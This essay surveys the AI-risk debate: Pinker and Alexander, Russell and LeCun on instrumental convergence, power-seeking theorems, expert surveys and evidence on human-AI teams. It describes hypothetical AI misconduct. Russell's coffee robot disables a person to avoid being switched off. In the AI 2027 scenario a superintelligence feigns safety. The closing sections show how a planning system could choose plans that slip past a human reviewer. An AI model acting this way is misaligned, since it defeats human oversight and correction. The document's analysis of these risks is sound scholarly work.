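Pinker's first argument is a better version of Kelly's. He thinks doomsday scenarios rest on the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power, which can be extrapolated from animals to dull people to clever people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

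Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point they will surpass people. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so just short of the human level. He added that mental abilities tend to be correlated. Psychologists call the common factor in people *g*, and have found something similar in rats, other primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

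The comparison between generations of AI is weaker evidence of a common factor than it looks. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both grow with age. Newer models have had more computing power and data than older ones, so they could improve at everything even if no common factor called intelligence exists. But Alexander's forecast doesn't depend on why the abilities rise together. If they keep doing so, a system that is far better than people at mathematics probably won't stay very bad at planning.

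Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two joined a debate about GPT-3, which could not reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to the two already there. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* recalls that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and four years later a model just beyond GPT-6 solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted it would "improve exponentially". He was doubting the speed of progress, so it is slightly unfair to count this as a prediction that progress would stop, but it too now looks wrong.

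Bad predictions suggest that Pinker's description of intelligence is not much use for forecasting, though they don't refute it. Every model so far has been "good at some problems and bad at others", but we can't use that description to predict which problems the next one will still be bad at.

Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is more convincing. A system cannot work out how a new drug affects the liver by thought alone, and experiments on living things take time however clever the experimenter is. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine becomes all-powerful over a weekend, but a weaker reason to think AI is safe in general. In Russell's cancer example, the machine gives everybody tumours because it can't find the cure without test subjects. A system that depends on experiments has a reason to acquire laboratories, materials and money.

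### Horns, coffee and the drive to dominate

A superintelligence might be possible and still be harmless if it had no ambition. Pinker complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do".

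LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Russell answered with a small Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each result, and the rewards. In Russell's model, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

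Suppose the robot earns 1 point for fetching the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off first. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button that disables the person. It therefore presses the button, and would do so even if the chance were one in a million. It needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to do this. Russell said the point could not be answered because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

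The model certainly refutes the claim that a machine will protect itself only if someone builds in the instinct. But it leaves out almost everything that would restrain a real robot, and Zador and LeCun each add some of this to the model.

Zador added that attacking people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because they may fight back. If the attack fails 10% of the time and the robot then gets switched off, attacking is now worth 0.90 points and leaving the person alone is still worth 0.99, so the robot leaves her alone. In general, it attacks only if attacking is safer. This is more reassuring about weak machines than about strong ones, whose attacks would fail less often.

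LeCun added a safeguard to the robot's objective, a penalty for disabling a person. If the penalty is 2 points and the coffee is worth 1, pressing the button scores −1, so the robot will never press it. In this model, any penalty larger than the value of the coffee is enough, whatever the chance of being switched off. LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and replied, "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

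But the penalty covers only the action somebody thought of. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. The new objective doesn't penalize this, so the robot builds the forcefield and earns the full point. Russell replied that he is also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. One can penalize forcefields too and then look for the next gap, as with the self-driving car that brakes too hard.

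LeCun also argued that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a single cup, but a robot that keeps an office supplied never finishes. He said that people could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong, as Facebook had done after its own mistakes. This works if the machine lets them, but a machine with the wrong objective has some reason not to. He also said that a machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. They do beat them at chess, but defending people against every kind of attack a general planner might devise is hardly a specialised task. Bengio pointed out that the defender could have the wrong objective too.

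LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said that this proved his point. LeCun thought one would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine a bad objective, yet his own employer had given one to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. Both are right about what happened, since clever people do choose bad objectives for powerful systems and have so far been able to change them afterwards.

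LeCun then wrote that he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to update it and should do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective people could no longer change. Soares and his colleagues had left the same problem open in 2015. LeCun rated the risk as very low and insisted that people would have to design an existential threat explicitly. Russell answered with the example of climate change, which fossil fuel companies did not design. Global warming probably won't kill everybody, but it shows that planetary harm can be a side effect of pursuing something else.

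Bengio, who mediated, suspected that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance that people can solve misalignment, while Russell was not. Bengio himself was not sure that people could solve it, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would. Four years later he began campaigning publicly about the danger.

LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that without even the hint of a design for one, those debating the risk were "arguing about the sex of angels". That argument no longer holds, because companies now sell autonomous AI systems by subscription.

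### From one robot to most robots

The researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, mostly sided with Russell and Bengio in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* but found that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Russell's model concerns one robot with one goal, whereas Turner and his colleagues tried to prove something about most goals.

In a simplified version, a robot can end up in one of four states and stay there. One is being switched off, and the robot can reach the other three only by staying on. If we give each state a value and shuffle the values among the states in every possible way, the highest value falls on the "off" state in a quarter of the shuffles. In the other three quarters, the robot does best by staying on. Turner and his colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021, that "most" reward functions, in this sense of "most", favour keeping options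 open over shutting down.

Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the robot can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the rest of the world still has three, the highest value falls inside Dreamland in 100 of every 103 shuffles. By the same reasoning, nearly every robot would enter Dreamland.

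If that is right, we could make dangerous robots safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it is wrong, the reason must be that a sensible robot would value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are so similar. But then counting states is a poor guide to what a robot will do, including whether it will avoid being switched off. Thorstad also observes that a robot acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The theorem would be informative about real systems only if training picked values more or less by shuffling, and it doesn't. Even a robot that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower humanity, unless it sees that as necessary for staying on.

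That leaves the argument over drives unsettled. LeCun was wrong that self-preservation has to come from a built-in instinct. But the best-known attempt to prove that most machines will seek power depends on a way of counting possibilities that gives absurd results when the same possibilities are divided up differently.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that people had set, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that such behaviour is inevitable, given how Brooks set up the case. If the best plan for reaching the goal harms people, whoever set the goal left out something people value.

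Russell is answering a slightly different claim. Brooks doubted that the machine could fail to *understand* the harm, whereas Russell's machine understands it but has no goal of avoiding it. This is the orthogonality thesis again, and Russell credits David Hume with refuting the idea that intelligence brings the right goals with it. "Refuted" is strong, since Kantian philosophers still hold that reason alone can give a being moral aims. But few people would want to rely on machines acquiring moral aims that way.

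In a more practical version of Brooks's point, Thorstad argues that as systems meet a wider range of situations in training, their goals will be able to go wrong in fewer ways, much as happens in people. Goals and intelligence could then be linked in practice, even if they don't have to be. Experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

### Who worries, and what they know

Some replies explain why people believe the argument instead of addressing it. ITIF's Luddite Award was one example. Oren Etzioni, criticizing Musk and Hawking, wrote that people have feared every new technology since the weavers and their looms, and that "when we don't know, our fearful minds fill in the details".

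Russell answered that Hawking was no stranger to scientific reasoning, that Musk had invested in many AI projects, and that it would be even odder to call Turing, Wiener or Marvin Minsky unqualified to discuss AI. He said the charge of Luddism was like calling nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out the need to control the fission reaction. Turing, Wiener and Minsky are his stronger examples, because being a great physicist or investing in AI doesn't make somebody an expert on it. Etzioni may well have been right about some of the people who were frightened in 2015, but ignorance can't be the general explanation if founders of the field had the same worry.

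Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found nearly the reverse of what Etzioni supposed. The experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Many of the 111 were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to these ideas. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim at issue between Russell and LeCun.

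The survey can't establish that sceptics doubt the risk because they have read less about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes close to that conclusion, citing the survey for the claim that experts disagree partly because of how much exposure they have had to the main considerations. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern even if the reading changed nobody's mind. Worried people also coined most of the vocabulary, so familiarity with it isn't evidence that they are right. Similarly, people who know what a trine and an ascendant are are more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that doesn't support astrology's claims.

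The sample is small, too. Even if Field had drawn the 111 experts at random from the whole profession, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. To find out whether learning the arguments makes experts worry, researchers would have to teach the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts and compare the two halves afterwards. The survey does undermine Etzioni's version of the reply, in which people are afraid because they lack knowledge, since the experts who knew least about the arguments tended to be calm.

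In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recounts that he had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but knew that he had thought much less about AI and that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the same medal, then gave up mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be and thought the stakes too high to leave the question unresolved, rather than because he shared Tsimerman's alarm.

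### Did the companies make it up?

The newest attack on motives is that AI companies invented the danger, or at least promote it, to sell their products. The science writer Philip Ball made one of the more thoughtful versions of this charge in October 2026, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which calls the threat "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He wants critics to challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

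Ball's best point is that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the newspapers mostly assumed that people who build a technology must know best what it will do. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god," rather than asking how he arrived at the figure. Building a system and forecasting its effects on the world are different skills, and plenty of inventors have been bad at forecasting.

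His claim about where the story came from is much weaker, and his own article contains evidence against it. He writes that the warnings are not new and that Bostrom, Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares gave them earlier. None of the four became known through work at an AI company. Turing and Wiener warned about machines before there was an AI industry to impose the story.

Alexander answered the general charge a week later. He distinguishes versions in which companies warn about AI to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out smaller competitors. He argues against all of them that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion of the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and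 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Some people have also risked losing money to give the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Sceptics can have a financial interest in AI too. LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the founders of modern AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

This refutes the idea that the companies made the danger up. But Alexander doesn't have enough evidence to claim that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees. A list of people who resigned over the danger includes only worried people, so it can't show how many colleagues stayed because they were not worried. Executives can also benefit from warnings they sincerely believe. Amodei may have believed in 2013 exactly what he believes now, even if the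 warnings also help his company's marketing by making its products sound impressive.

Alexander retells a story from The New Yorker that illustrates how, from early on, some people at OpenAI were concerned about the danger and others about money. In 2017 Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

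In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport says he thinks AI companies' staff believe in superintelligence so devoutly that they are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". If Newport is right that they are sincere, their warnings are not a sales trick, though they may have other faults.

How much a speaker's knowledge and motives matter depends on what the warning rests on. Readers can check Russell's coffee model without knowing his motives, and it would be just as valid whoever had paid for it. But a listener who can't inspect the reasoning behind Hinton's estimate has to rely on Hinton, so it is sensible to ask what he knows and what he has to gain. He left Google so that he could speak more freely.

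### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker resumed the exchange on 23 November with an essay that opens with the ending of AI 2027, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In it, a superintelligence pretends to be safe, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everybody in mid-2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at one in five in one essay and one in three in another. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

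He had made a related complaint three years earlier, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with approval. He wrote that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He is right about a story like AI 2027, because every added detail makes it more vivid but less probable, as each added step does in Carlsmith's argument. But people can doubt that story about 2030 and still think that AI could kill people in some other way.

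Pinker's criticism of the numbers has a great deal of support, including from people who take the risk seriously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, concedes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom and that every estimate is a subjective judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls the experts' figures "guesstimates". They run from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, and so wide a range also suggests that the experts have no agreed method.

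Idle Words' 2016 talk gives a good example of such a method. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos analyzed whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. We have no comparable laws for predicting what a superintelligence would do. Nor can anybody check the track record of people who forecast extinction, as one can with people who forecast rain, because extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

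These objections apply equally to low estimates. LeCun's 0% is as much a mood as Alexander's one in three, and it is more extreme. Pinker is also estimating a probability when he calls most of the scenarios "preposterous", though he gives no number. If the Los Alamos physicists had been unable to do the calculation, "nobody can put a number on it" would not have been a good reason to go ahead with the test.

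The vagueness does matter when a precaution would itself do great harm. Suppose that slowing AI down would cause 10 million deaths by delaying medicines, and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the slowdown would save 160 million lives on average if the risk is 20%, but only 8 million, fewer than it would take, if the risk is 1%. Nobody has a method that can tell 20% from 1%. A precaution that had the same effect on the risk but did harm equivalent to only a thousand deaths would be worth taking at either figure. Pinker's criticism is therefore a serious problem for people who want a long halt to AI development on the strength of an estimate, but hardly a problem for people who want more safety research.

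The exchange was sometimes personal. Alexander wrote that he would have liked to watch Pinker "squirm" on a stage, and called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker apologised for any offence and asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. That is good advice, but Pinker did not quite follow it in his remark about alpha-male psychology, which explained the idea by the psychology of the people who hold it.

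Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their insults suggest. The subtitle of Pinker's first letter includes the words "the dangers of AI are real", and by Robbins's account both men want regulation. They differ over how people would lose control. Pinker is reassured that AI runs on chips people make and electricity people generate. Alexander expects people to hand control of both to the machines. Pinker's safeguard is real for now, since a data centre would not run for long without staff. How long it lasts depends on how much of the work in chip factories and power stations people keep doing.

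## "People and machines will work as teams", from 2017 to now

On 27 June 2017 David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson AI business, wrote to the US Congress to ask for policies that would encourage AI rather than hold it back. He complained about talk of "massive job loss, or even an eventual AI 'overlord' that controls humanity", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*. Gizmodo, which was unimpressed, quoted his view that people who actually work on machine intelligence and apply it in business know such fears have no basis. He also wrote that valuable AI systems are "specifically designed to augment human intelligence, not replace workers".

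Kenny was answering two separate worries, job loss and loss of human control. AI could take most jobs while people stayed in charge of it. His answer is also about what designers intend. IBM still holds to it, and IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* adds that people remain responsible for decisions. But other companies can design AI to replace people, and a customer who buys a system as an assistant may later find that it works well enough on its own.

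Russell said a cynic might see all this as public relations, meant to sugarcoat the elimination of the clients' employees, but he thought the reply moved the ball forward "a few inches". He agreed that teams are desirable. But a team fails if its members want different things, so he argued that proposing teams highlights the problem of misalignment without solving it.

This is slightly too strong, because people often work with others whose aims differ from theirs. A house surveyor wants a fee and the buyer wants to know the house's condition, but they cooperate well enough because the buyer can get a second opinion, refuse to pay or go to court. A human-machine team, in which a person and an AI system share a task and the person keeps a real say, might work in the same way even if the machine's objective were somewhat wrong. The reply therefore depends on whether people can still tell when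 a machine's work is bad and overrule it.

### Merging with the machines

Some people want a closer partnership, with electronic hardware attached directly to the brain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects human thinking to be mostly non-biological by the late 2030s or the 2040s, and the non-biological part to be able to "model, simulate and understand fully the biological part". Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink is developing brain implants, sees merging more as self-defence. He thinks that without it humans would be left behind, with about the status of a house cat.

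In 2019 Russell saw two main technical obstacles to linking brains with machines. The first is connecting a device to brain tissue and keeping it powered. The second is that nobody understands how the brain carries out higher thought, so nobody knows where to connect the device or what it should do. He thought both might be overcome, because the brain does much of the work of adapting to a device. People with cochlear implants, for example, learn to hear speech even though the engineers never fully worked out how a natural cochlea analyses sound.

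Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed below the shoulders, learned to move a computer cursor and play chess by thought. This ability is valuable to him, but the implant replaces a mouse and doesn't add to his intelligence.

Russell's main objection was that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". The remark is a good one but a weak argument, since an unpleasant remedy can still work. A better objection is that merging doesn't solve the alignment problem. The electronic part would have an objective too, and a faster connection to somebody's brain doesn't make that objective the right one. Musk hopes the machine will relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion and basic drives.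 The cortex often serves those drives, but it also overrules them, as when a hungry person keeps to a diet.

In Kurzweil's version, it also isn't clear what the biological part would still contribute if the electronic part fully understood it and thought far better. To protect people, merging would have to be safe and available to billions of them before AI became dangerous. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047.

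### Chess, with and without a partner

Chess players tried working with machines early on. Kasparov, the former world champion, described his experience in The New York Review of Books in 2010. In 1985 he played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat him. The next year, in León, Spain, he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a PC. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with the computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov had been better at calculating tactics, but now both players had software to do that.

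In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines beat even the strongest machines, including Hydra, a supercomputer designed for chess. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that their opponents included grandmasters rated 1,000 points above them. Under the Elo rating system, a player that much weaker should get about one point in 300 games. Some people suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was secretly helping them. Kasparov denied it and said the rules would probably have allowed help from anyone.

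Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" beats both a strong computer alone and a strong human who uses a machine badly. The idea spread well beyond chess. Chess players called a team of a human and a machine a "centaur", and by 2016 the US deputy defence secretary was talking about "centaur warfighting".

The final was only four games long and the amateurs won it 2½–1½, so luck may have helped, but they probably contributed something too. They ran four different chess programs, and choosing between the suggestions took skill because the programs of 2005 still made mistakes that another program or a patient person could catch.

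That skill is now worth very little. In 2017 a chess engine won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best mixed team came third. Engines now play at about 3,600 Elo, according to Friedel (2026) in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team in 1997, told a reader that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games against such an engine.

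Human effort now makes little difference to results in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and think about a move for days. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a veteran player, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. In the 32nd, according to a comment on *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, nobody won or lost more than two games, leaving aside the player who came last. The players still put in a great deal of work, but it gains them little because everybody's engine is close to perfect. Games between engines also tend to end in draws, so the organisers of the main engine championship start them from risky, unbalanced positions, according to The Spectator Australia.

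A defender of teams could argue that a person with an engine is never weaker than the engine alone, because the person can always play the move it suggests. But a person who always does this adds nothing, and one who sometimes overrules the engine can make its play worse as well as better.

Kasparov now says that the danger from AI comes from "bad actors" and that the machine is "an amplifier" of good and bad. But an amplifier needs somebody to supply its input, and a chess engine no longer needs anybody to choose its moves. People still decide that it should play chess and try to win. Because the rules define winning, chess can show that people no longer add skill, but it cannot show that they have nothing to add to questions about what people want.

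### What the experiments found

The US National Academies describe an effective human-AI team as one that performs better than either the person or the machine alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) checked how often teams manage this. They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

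They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the team scores 2.3 points less than the better partner would have scored alone. Their averages were:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better partner |
|---|---|
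| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The teams did beat people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64, so both sides of an argument about teams can cite the same study. AI usually helps people, but on average the team does no better than its stronger member would alone. The gain for creative work could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 measured effects, but the difference between creative work and decisions was statistically significant.

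The last two rows of the table matter most for the reply. A team gains when the person is the better partner and loses when the AI is better, so as AI improves, more tasks should move from the fourth row to the fifth.

One set of experiments shows how this can happen. In each task, participants saw an AI's answer and then gave their own. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When it was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. People who do barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

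Comparing a team with its better partner is a demanding and slightly unfair test, because the researchers know afterwards which partner did better, while an employer may have to guess in advance. Choosing the higher of two measured scores also tends to pick one slightly inflated by luck. The study also leaves out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where teams may be most useful. But these points are unlikely to account for a loss as large as 0.54.

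Most of the experiments predate today's language models, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The margins of error of the old and new losses overlap, so it isn't clear that teams have got worse, but better AI has not eliminated the loss. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a score for the AI alone, so for most of them we can't tell whether the AI would have done better without the person.

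The 2026 results offer some hope for better teams, because those in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better than the rest. The 2024 study had found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to tell whether it helped. Both results are correlations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It makes sense, though, that a person helps more by doing the part she is better at than by second-guessing a machine on the part it does better.

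### When a reviewer helps

In the usual human-machine team, the AI proposes an answer and a person approves or changes it. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study left the final decision to a person.

Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. A reviewer looks at every answer, fixes a share *s* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. After her review, the proportion of right answers is

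a + (1 − a)s − af,

so she helps only if (1 − a)s is greater than af. Suppose she fixes half of the errors and spoils one right answer in twenty, so that s = 0.5 and f = 0.05. For every 1,000 answers, this happens:

| AI's accuracy | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 50 | 95.0% |

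When the AI is 90% accurate, she helps slightly. At 98% she makes the results considerably worse, though she is just as careful and skilled, because the AI leaves her very few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. She breaks even when the AI's accuracy is s/(s + f), which is about 91% here. To help at 98%, she would have to spoil no more than one right answer in a hundred. A reviewer who judges right and wrong answers correctly nine times in ten breaks even at 90%, which is also where the robot in the off-switch game does better by ignoring an equally fallible person.

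The bird and hotel experiments fit this well. In both, the AI got 27 of every 100 answers wrong. People working with it reached 90% accuracy on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors. On the hotel reviews they reached only 69%, so they must have introduced four more errors per 100 answers than they corrected.

She could review only the answers the AI marks as uncertain. Suppose the AI gets 98% of 1,000 answers right and marks 100 as uncertain, including 15 of its 20 errors. If she checks only those 100, she fixes 7.5 errors and spoils 4.25 right answers on average. This raises the accuracy to about 98.3%, while reviewing everything would lower it to 94.1%. It works only if the AI can mark the answers that are likely to be wrong, and it leaves the five errors the AI was confident about uncorrected.

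Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. At 98% the reviewer spoils 4.9 right answers for each error she fixes, so she is still worth having if an error that gets through does more than about five times as much harm as a needless correction. That condition is easily met when the error could be a catastrophe and the needless correction only wastes somebody's afternoon. The arithmetic therefore supports taking people out of routine work, but not out of decisions that could end in disaster.

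For those decisions, the outcome depends almost entirely on *s*, the share of bad answers she catches. The experiments are less reassuring about *s* than they look, because a program that identifies birds does not try to disguise its mistakes, while a misaligned system that plans might choose the bad plan most likely to get past her. Suppose she would catch any one bad plan half the time, and the system has ten of them and can predict how she would react to each. If her reactions are independent, the chance that at least one plan would get past her is over 99.9%, so a catch rate that would stop half of all accidental errors gives her almost no protection against a system that chooses what to show her.

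### Radiologists with an assistant

Some of the best evidence for teams comes from medicine. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the AI's help, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describe.

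Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and did 44% less reading. These figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which adds that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This suggests the AI was finding dangerous cancers early, not just harmless ones. The full results, published by Gommers and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, show that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

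The evidence grew firmer as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI help for clinicians, reports that the difference in detection among the first 80,033 women, 6.1 versus 5.1 per 1,000, narrowly missed statistical significance.

This doesn't contradict the averages from Vaccaro and colleagues. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and most teams do well by that measure. It had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show whether adding radiologists improved on AI alone. It also divided the work, using AI to choose where a second reader would be most useful, like the reviewer who checks only the uncertain answers.

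*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) comes closer to testing AI without a human partner. It ran Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women's records for 39 months. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It also raised slightly more false alarms, about 57 per 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 48 for the reader. In a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%.

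So the AI was already better than one radiologist at finding cancers, and in that situation teams on average do worse than the machine alone. This does not show that radiologists are useless. The study did not directly test whether a radiologist working with the AI beats the AI by itself. When the researchers ran the system on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the data differed enough from the old mammograms that they had to recalibrate its threshold for raising an alarm. Someone has to notice problems like that, which takes a different skill from reading mammograms.

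The case for keeping radiologists is stronger if AI has stopped improving at this task. *Performance across different versions*, a Norwegian study, suggests that it may have. The system it studied gave a mammogram with cancer a higher score than one without about 93% of the time, and three others tested in Norway were within a percentage point of that. If this is the limit, the best way to find more cancers may be to combine AI and radiologists more cleverly. But similar scores from systems of the same generation are weak evidence of a limit, and chess programs also once looked as if they would always need a human partner.

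### Over-trust and the cost of a careful reviewer

Real reviewers don't stay equally attentive as the machine improves, though everything above assumes they do. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people often follow an AI's suggestion without looking any further, and that others ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation. The first habit, over-trust, is more worrying for safety, and it tends to grow as the machine gets better. Someone who checks 200 answers a day will meet four errors a day if the AI is right 98% of the time, but only one a week if it is right 99.9% of the time. If she stops reading and approves everything, it may be a long time before anybody notices.

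A reviewer's employer may not want to find out whether she reads what she approves. In the example where the machine is 98% accurate, a conscientious reviewer lowers accuracy to 94.1%, while one who approves everything without reading it leaves it at 98%. A manager who looks only at average accuracy will prefer the second reviewer, and may then wonder why the company pays her. Everyone still counts her as a safeguard even though she no longer catches errors.

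Showing the AI's reasons might help the human partner stay alert. The 2024 study found no overall benefit from explanations or from telling people how confident the AI was. In the 2026 study, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but there is no sign that they helped teams outperform whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. A clear explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

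Even a reviewer who improves the results may cost too much. At 90% accuracy she adds five right answers per 1,000. If each review takes five minutes, the 1,000 reviews take 83 hours, or nearly 17 hours for every extra right answer. Few companies would pay for that unless mistakes were expensive for the company itself. A rival without a reviewer will be faster, cheaper and hardly less accurate. Companies don't have to be reckless to feel pressure to remove people, and sometimes removing them is entirely reasonable. Many countries are short of experienced breast radiologists, so patients benefit when a screening programme needs 44% less of the radiologists' time.

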